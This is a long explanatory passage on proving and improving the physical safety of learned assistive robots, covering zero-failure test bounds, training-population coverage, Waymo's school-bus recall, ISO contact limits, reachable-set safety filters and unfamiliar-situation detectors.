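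A simulator does not have to be exact. With domain randomization, the true friction only has to fall within the training range, and the developer can check this by measuring friction on a real robot. A mannequin with force sensors can stand in for a person in tests of hard contact.

Population coverage can support a safety claim only for quantities that the simulator contains. Varying friction or mass will not show whether a rigid simulated forearm would bruise, and testing on a mannequin will not show how a person would flinch. Whether the simulator predicts human reactions is hardest to check for the most dangerous events, because researchers cannot subject volunteers to them.

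### What a test without failures can establish

A developer might try to avoid these premises by testing the finished robot many times and counting failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

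The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For someone who uses the robot 20 times a day, tests without a single failure give these limits:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 219 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 22 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.2 |
| 21,900 | 0.014% | 1 |
| 219,000 | 0.0014% | 0.1 |

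A rate of about 22 failures a year is still consistent with 1,000 trials without a failure. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the test is too short to show it. One failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/$n$, or 35 failures a year.

The trials also have to be independent. If ten people each try the robot 100 times, the 1,000 trials cover only ten people. Suppose the robot always fails with some people and never with others. If it fails with none of the ten, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails with fewer than 26% of people.

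A run of trials without a failure is weaker evidence of safety if the developer kept testing new versions until one passed. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 equally bad versions, the chance that at least one of them passes is 64%. The developer also has to restart the count of trials after each repair, because retraining can introduce regressions, which makes trials of the old policy weak evidence about the new one.

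Above all, the bound applies only to the population from which the trials came. A million simulated trials with people who never flinch would put a very low limit on failures with such people, but that limit would not apply to people who do flinch.

### How a small uncovered share can dominate

Suppose the training population covers 99% of real use, and the robot fails there once in 10,000 uses. In the uncovered 1%, it fails once in five uses. Both rates are made up. The overall failure rate is

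$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.0021$$

| Part of real use | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per million uses | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 99% | 0.0001 | 99 | 5% |
| Uncovered | 1% | 0.2 | 2,000 | 95% |

If more training on the same population made this robot ten times more reliable in the covered part, its total failures would fall by only 4%. Halving the uncovered share would cut them by 48%, even if the robot got no better in the covered part.

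Tests drawn from the training population would not reveal the problem. A test of 5,000 such trials has a 61% chance of producing no failures, in which case the developer would calculate an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. The true rate in use is 3.5 times that bound. A much smaller test drawn from real use would be more likely to reveal the problem. Among 1,000 supervised uses, about ten would fall in the uncovered part, and the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 88%.

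The calculation does not show which users experience the failures. If everyone spends 1% of their time in uncovered situations, each user can expect about 15 failures a year. If instead one user in a hundred is always in uncovered situations, that user can expect four failures a day, and the other 99 can expect fewer than one a year each.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

No assistive robot has a long public record of use, but driverless cars do. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to company data in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), these cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

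This excellent average did not rule out a specific failure. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while students were getting off. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

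According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes wrongly determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on, which these features had not caused before.

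By this account the fault was new, as a regression would be, but the report does not link it to robustness training. Waymo engineers identified the fault in October. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task.

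CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and that a district spokesperson said the company refused. A bus camera in Austin recorded another apparent violation on 19 December. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) reports that by then the cameras had recorded at least 22 since the start of the school year, seven of them with children in view. The count later rose to 24.

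One of the later incidents went wrong in a different way, according to a preliminary account by NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

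The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but correcting the software's judgment about blocking the bus would not, by itself, prevent a person from giving a mistaken answer. A developer who checked a repair only against the original fault would miss that such an answer could lead to the same dangerous result.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the regulator as writing that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. NHTSA also intends to find out what caused the incidents.

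A query does not establish that the fix failed. Most incidents could have followed the fix even if it worked fairly well, because the period after it was longer. By Waymo's account, the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. Suppose the regulator's count covers those two months and eight later months of school, with equal traffic each month. If the fix cut the incident rate by 70%, about 55% of the incidents would still have come after it. Waymo's fleet also grew, covering nearly four million miles a week by mid-2026, and more traffic after the fix would raise that share.

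Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The public evidence therefore shows that the violations continued after the software fix, but not how much less often they happened.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Since the fleet was growing at the time, the lack of citations is some evidence that later changes worked. But calculating the 3/$n$ bound requires the number of encounters with stopped school buses, which Waymo's statement does not include. The period also includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera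 or an officer records it.

Waymo says that none of the Austin incidents caused a collision, so the injury-crash rate could not have revealed the problem. A developer who wants to know how a robot behaves near children has to count dangerous behavior near them, because the injury rate would change only after a child had been hurt.

The incidents show that a large fleet with good average performance kept making a recognizable mistake despite repairs in the field. They do not show how Waymo trained its software, so they are not evidence about any particular training population. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suggests in Génération-NT's *Les robotaxis Waymo continuent d'ignorer les bus scolaires malgré les correctifs* that the failures could be linked to a shift towards networks that learn the whole driving task by imitating people. This is a conjecture, and the recall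 report describes a more specific fault.

Another Waymo recall, in November 2026, involved a rarer combination of circumstances. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Officers directing traffic and obstructed views are both common, but a test that included each separately could still omit the two together.

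### The harm that coverage prevents

Coverage can prevent a great deal of harm even if it cannot prove that a robot is safe. People who reject a robot because of its remaining failures have to compare it with what would happen without it. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's data imply 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Keeping the cars off the road until they made no mistakes with school buses would also have given up that benefit.

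Independent research supports the direction of Waymo's figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal crash reports for driverless vehicles with police-reported crashes of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026), which gives the results by city. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

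Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because the reporting rules differ. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' research body IIHS, concludes that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". That conclusion is reasonable, but it is also consistent with the fleet having a serious weakness in one situation.

Human drivers make the same mistake with school buses. On 12 January, a Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus in Austin. Four of the five went by while the Waymo car was standing still. The Waymo car's behavior was poor, but not unusual compared with that of the other drivers on that street.

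Software failures spread differently from human ones. A careless driver endangers people near one car, whereas the August release put the same fault into more than 3,000 vehicles. Repairs spread the same way. Waymo updated its whole fleet in less than two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

Human carers also scrape skin, lose their grip and misunderstand what someone wants, and many people who need help have no carer beside them for much of the day. Suppose a carer causes a harmful contact in 0.5% of uses, which is another made-up number. The robot in the mixture example, with an overall rate of 0.21%, would cause 58% fewer harmful contacts, even though its training population did not cover 1% of use.

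This is a strong reason to develop the robot and widen its training population, but a weaker reason for any particular person to accept the robot. If the uncovered 1% consists of one user in a hundred, the robot is 50 times safer than the carer for the other 99 and 40 times more dangerous for that one. The developer would need evidence about whether a given user is covered before giving the robot the carer's job.

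## Safeguards that do not rely on the training population

A developer who cannot tell whether the training population covers a particular user can add safeguards that work in much the same way for any user. Some limit what the robot can physically do, while others override its actions or stop it. Each safeguard still depends on some other assumption, and does not protect the user when that assumption is false.

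### Limits on speed, force and pressure

The simplest safeguard is a controller, separate from the policy, that caps the arm's speed and the force of its motors. If $m$ is the arm's effective mass (the mass a person would feel at the point of contact) and $v$ is its speed, the arm carries energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

A robot with an effective mass of 3 kg has 1.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and about 0.09 joules at 0.25 metres per second. Capping its speed at 0.25 instead of 1 metre per second therefore cuts the energy by a factor of 16, whatever the policy outputs. A robot that flails after a small jerk would still flail, but it would hit much less hard.

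Slowing the arm reduces the peak force of a blow less than it reduces the energy. If the person's body compresses like a spring of stiffness $k$, an arm of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ stops once all its energy has gone into the spring, and the peak force is $v\sqrt{mk}$. With a made-up stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the peak force is 274 newtons at the higher speed and 68 at the lower one.

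A speed cap does not protect someone whose arm is trapped between the tool and an armrest. The motors keep pushing, and the force can rise to the motors' limit however slowly the tool arrived, so robots that touch people also need a force limit. A sharp tool needs a pressure limit too, because 10 newtons on a square millimetre of skin produces 100 times the pressure of 10 newtons on a square centimetre.

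These limits work only if the thresholds suit the user's body, since a pressure that leaves a healthy adult unmarked may tear fragile skin. They also work only if the robot supplies most of the speed. If the person lurches towards the tool at 1 metre per second while the tool approaches at 0.25, the collision can involve up to 2.3 joules, 25 times the energy from the tool's motion alone.

Some tasks also need more force than a low force limit allows. Supporting half the weight of a 70 kg person takes about 340 newtons, so a robot limited to 10 newtons, a suitable limit for scratching, could not help anyone stand.

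A developer can make the limits less restrictive by matching them to the type of contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) presents SARA shield, which checks whether a possible contact could trap a body part or only push it aside. It then verifies that the robot's energy stays below the pain and injury thresholds for that body part and type of contact. In experiments, the robot met these limits and performed significantly better than with earlier methods.

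### What the safety standards require

The most detailed rules on contact between robots and people are for factories. ISO, the international standards body, published the current edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an industrial installation must have an emergency stop, a protective stop, and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. The standard also distinguishes contacts that clamp a body part from those that push it away, and sets force and pressure limits for them. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers that follow the standard have been presumed to meet the EU safety requirements it covers.

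The contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016). ISO still publishes this specification but is developing a replacement. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066 and puts the contact limits in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance, not requirements.

A scratching robot falls outside ISO 10218. The standard assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult, and it excludes healthcare, aids for physically impaired people, household products and the lifting of people.

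ISO 13482, which covers service robots in homes and businesses, is a closer fit. The draft of its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has clauses on physical contact, speed, force, stopping, power failure and autonomous decisions. Manufacturers who use figures from certain older machinery standards must consider whether those figures suit the intended users, especially elderly people and children. But the draft sets no requirements for transporting people, and it excludes medical devices, so a developer who sells the scratching arm as a medical device would need other standards.

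In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft that would replace the 2014 edition. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a training page from the testing company Intertek, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition may have come out since.

### Safety filters and reachable sets

A speed cap slows harmless movements along with dangerous ones. A safety filter instead checks each action the policy outputs and overrides it only if the action could lead to a forbidden state, such as a moving tool touching a person's face.

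Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the tool is moving towards the face at 0.5 metres per second and the policy acts ten times a second. The brakes slow the tool by 1.5 metres per second every second, but disturbances such as a tug on the arm can raise or lower this by up to 0.5. If the policy continues for one more step and the robot then brakes, the tool travels 5 cm during the step and another 6.25 to 12.5 cm while braking, so it stops 11.25 to 17.5 cm closer to the face than it started.

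These stopping points are part of the reachable set, which contains every state that the permitted disturbances could produce. If the face is 15 cm away, the set includes a collision and the filter has to brake immediately, but at 18 cm it can let the policy continue.

Sometimes swerving or retreating works better than braking, so the general method considers every response. Let $g(x)$ be the margin between state $x$ and the nearest forbidden state, with negative values for forbidden states. If the robot takes action $u$ and the disturbance is $d$, the next state is $f(x,u,d)$. The largest margin that the robot can guarantee from now on is

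$$V(x) = \min\left\{\, g(x),\; \max_u \min_d V(f(x,u,d)) \,\right\}$$

When $V(x)$ is zero or more, the robot can avoid every forbidden state under any disturbance within the bounds. The filter allows an action only if $V$ is also zero or more at every state the action could lead to.

This guarantee does not depend on how common each disturbance is or whether the policy has trained with it. It does require the disturbances to stay within their bounds, the model $f$ to be accurate, and the robot's current state to be known. If a tug on the arm exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer holds.

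*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that exact calculation is also impractical for most robots. With 100 points per dimension, a grid for a five-dimensional system needs 10 billion points. A grid for the scratching arm's seven joint angles and seven joint speeds would need $10^{28}$ points, even if it left out the person.

### Learning a fallback and certifying it separately

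*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) addresses this by learning an escape policy and then checking it with a separate calculation. In simulation, one network learns to keep the system safe while another learns the most harmful disturbances within the bounds. A third network estimates $V$. Training keeps a leaderboard of the strongest earlier versions of the first two networks so that neither specializes against one opponent.

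Adversarial training of this kind can leave residual failures, so the researchers treat the learned policy as untrusted. When the robot is in use, the filter checks each proposed action in three steps:

1. Simulate the proposed action, followed by the learned fallback policy, to get a reference path.
2. Compute the reachable set around this path for all permitted disturbances.
3. Enlarge the set by the size of the vehicle and check whether it touches anything forbidden.

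If the check succeeds, the filter allows the action. If it fails, the robot follows the fallback that the previous check certified. A badly trained fallback makes the check fail more often, so the filter blocks more actions, but the guarantee still holds.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with five state dimensions, about the most for which an exact solution can be computed for comparison. The filter with the separate check had no safety violations. Versions that relied on the learned value, or on a simulated game against the learned disturbance, failed, but rarely.

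The researchers also showed a four-legged robot with 36 state dimensions resisting kicks and tugs on a rope, but it used the learned value without the reachable-set check, and they described the tests as work in progress. The perfect result for the car therefore does not extend to this robot, which is closer in complexity to an assistive arm beside a moving person.

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) has the same gap. Its guarantees apply to an exact mathematical certificate, while only experiments support its learned approximation of that certificate.

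### Filters on caregiving robots

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, tested a safety filter on robots that feed, bathe and groom people and prepare meals. The filter uses control barrier functions, which limit how fast the robot can approach a forbidden state. For a minimum distance of 10 cm from the person, the barrier function $h$ is the current distance minus 10 cm. The filter then requires

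$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$ per second, for example, the robot can approach at 0.4 metres per second from 30 cm away, at 0.1 from 15 cm, and not at all from 10 cm. At each step, the filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed.

Some constraints are hard, such as avoiding collisions. Others are preferences that the filter can relax, such as not blocking the user's view of the television. A language model chooses the preferences, and cameras supply the positions of people and objects. The table shows the share of time steps in which a simulated Kinova arm satisfied every constraint:

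| Scenario | No constraints | Filter | Filter with perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, watching television | 34.8% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Feeding, dining with others | 35.8% | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| Cooking near the user | 45.8% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Cooking with a caregiver present | 30.7% | 82.8% | 89.1% |
| Bathing on a bathtub chair | 33.6% | 75.2% | 83.1% |
| Bathing in bed | 41.6% | 65.9% | 73.5% |
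| Combing, watching television | 38.4% | 87.0% | 96.6% |
| Combing, talking to a caregiver | 33.3% | 85.3% | 95.7% |

The filter greatly improved every result. The range Wu and colleagues give in their text, 82.8% to 96.1%, leaves out the two bathing scenarios, where the filter did worst. The measure counts a blocked view the same as a collision, so the 65.9% for bathing in bed does not mean that the robot was dangerous a third of the time.

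Perfect perception raised the rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that the system is only as safe as its perception. A network that recognizes people may fail to detect someone under a blanket if its own training data included few such cases. The filter removes the need for the policy's training population to cover the user, but the recognition network's training data must still do so.

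The filter's formula also includes only the robot's motion. The filter can respond to a person's new position within milliseconds, but between updates it treats the person as stationary. Someone who moves towards the tool faster than the robot can retreat will still come too close.

For trials with real people, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose policy on 300 demonstrations of cutting and peeling. When a person approached, the filter turned the knife blade away and moved the robot back. The five participants, aged 20 to 26, rated the robot as safe. The trials show that a filter can work with a learned policy, but safety ratings from five young adults are weak evidence about injury rates among people who need care.

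### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A robot can also monitor how unfamiliar its situation is. One method trains several networks on the same data and measures how much their outputs differ, which tends to be more on unfamiliar inputs. When the disagreement passes a threshold, the robot stops or hands control to a person. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) builds a measure of uncertainty into a safety filter.

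The made-up robot from earlier fails once in 10,000 covered uses and once in five uncovered ones, which make up 1% of all uses. If stopping is harmless, a detector that stops the robot in 90% of uncovered uses and, by mistake, in 5% of covered ones would cut failures from about 21 to 3 per 10,000 uses. But 495 of its 585 stops would be false alarms. Someone who uses the robot 20 times a day would see it stop more than once a day on average, and might switch the detector off.

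This safeguard depends on dangerous situations looking unfamiliar. Many residual failures look familiar because they involve people or motions from the training population. The networks can all be confident and wrong, particularly if they differ only in random seed. Even to establish the 90% in the example, the developer would have to choose unfamiliar people to test with. The monitor in *RedVLA* also worked less well on tasks outside its training data.

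Detection can also come too late. If the detector needs four observations at ten per second, a tool moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 20 cm before it has them. Handing control to a person takes longer still, and that person can make mistakes, as Waymo's remote assistant did in Austin.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping and moving away is usually safe for the scratching robot, but it may not be for a robot that is lifting someone. When Ban and colleagues stopped their simulated robot partway through 60 lifts that had previously succeeded, none of the simulated people finished standing. They had risen by an average of 15 cm.

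The experiment did not measure injuries, but lifting a 70 kg person by 15 cm stores about 103 joules, almost 70 times the energy of the 3 kg arm moving at 1 metre per second. If the robot's arms go limp, the person can fall with that energy, however slowly the robot was moving. If the arms lock in place, a person with weak legs may be left hanging by the armpits.

A robot lifting a person from a chair needs a fallback that suits the stage of the lift. Early on, it could lower the person back onto the chair, unless the chair has moved. Near the top, it may be safer to finish. Both options require power, working sensors and an estimate of how much weight the person can bear. A filter that certifies stopping as its fallback would therefore certify the wrong action. In Ban and colleagues' trial with one able-bodied person, the robot moved slowly and an operator held an emergency stop, but the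 system did not directly regulate the lifting force.

Robots that balance on two legs have a similar problem, because they can fall when they lose power. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026) reports that ISO is developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for such industrial robots, and aims to publish it around May 2028.

### How much human motion to allow for

The main objection to safety filters is that bounds wide enough to include every human motion can leave the robot unable to help. The braking example shows why. The table gives the distance the tool must keep from the person's chest so that it can complete one more step and stop before contact, depending on how fast the chest might move towards it:

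| Tool speed | Person still | Person moves at up to 0.2 m/s | Person moves at up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 17.5 cm | 29.5 cm | 137.5 cm |
| 0.1 m/s | 1.5 cm | 5.5 cm | 41.5 cm |

When the bound is 0.2 metres per second, the robot can scratch an itch on the upper arm, 10 cm from the chest, at the lower speed. With a bound of 2 metres per second, the filter would keep the tool away from the arm altogether, which would keep the user safe from the robot but leave the itch unscratched.

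A safeguard can forbid only harmful contact instead of all contact, as SARA shield does. This works well for a blunt tool but less well for a razor or a fork.

Another reply is to restrict the bounds to likely motions, but this again relies on an assumption about the population. If the bound is 0.2 metres per second and people stay below it in 99.9% of uses, someone who uses the robot 20 times a day will exceed it about seven times a year. A user with frequent spasms could exceed it every day.

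*LEAP-CBF* offers a compromise by assuming a limit on the disturbance's total effort over time. A person might jerk hard once but is unlikely to keep jerking at full strength, so the filter doesn't have to guard against the worst movement at every moment. In experiments, it balanced safety and task performance better than the filters it was compared with. The developer still has to decide how much total effort to allow for.

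Setting a bound requires less knowledge about people than building a training population does. A policy may need different responses for many combinations of features, whereas a filter could use one limit per feature and ignore how often the combinations occur. The robot can also measure whether someone has exceeded a limit, so the developer gets a record of every breach the sensors detect.

A developer could set the limits separately for each user by recording their fastest movements in supervised sessions. This would suit someone whose tremor is much the same every day. But if a user has a violent spasm once a month on average, a week of continuous recording has about a 79% chance of capturing none.
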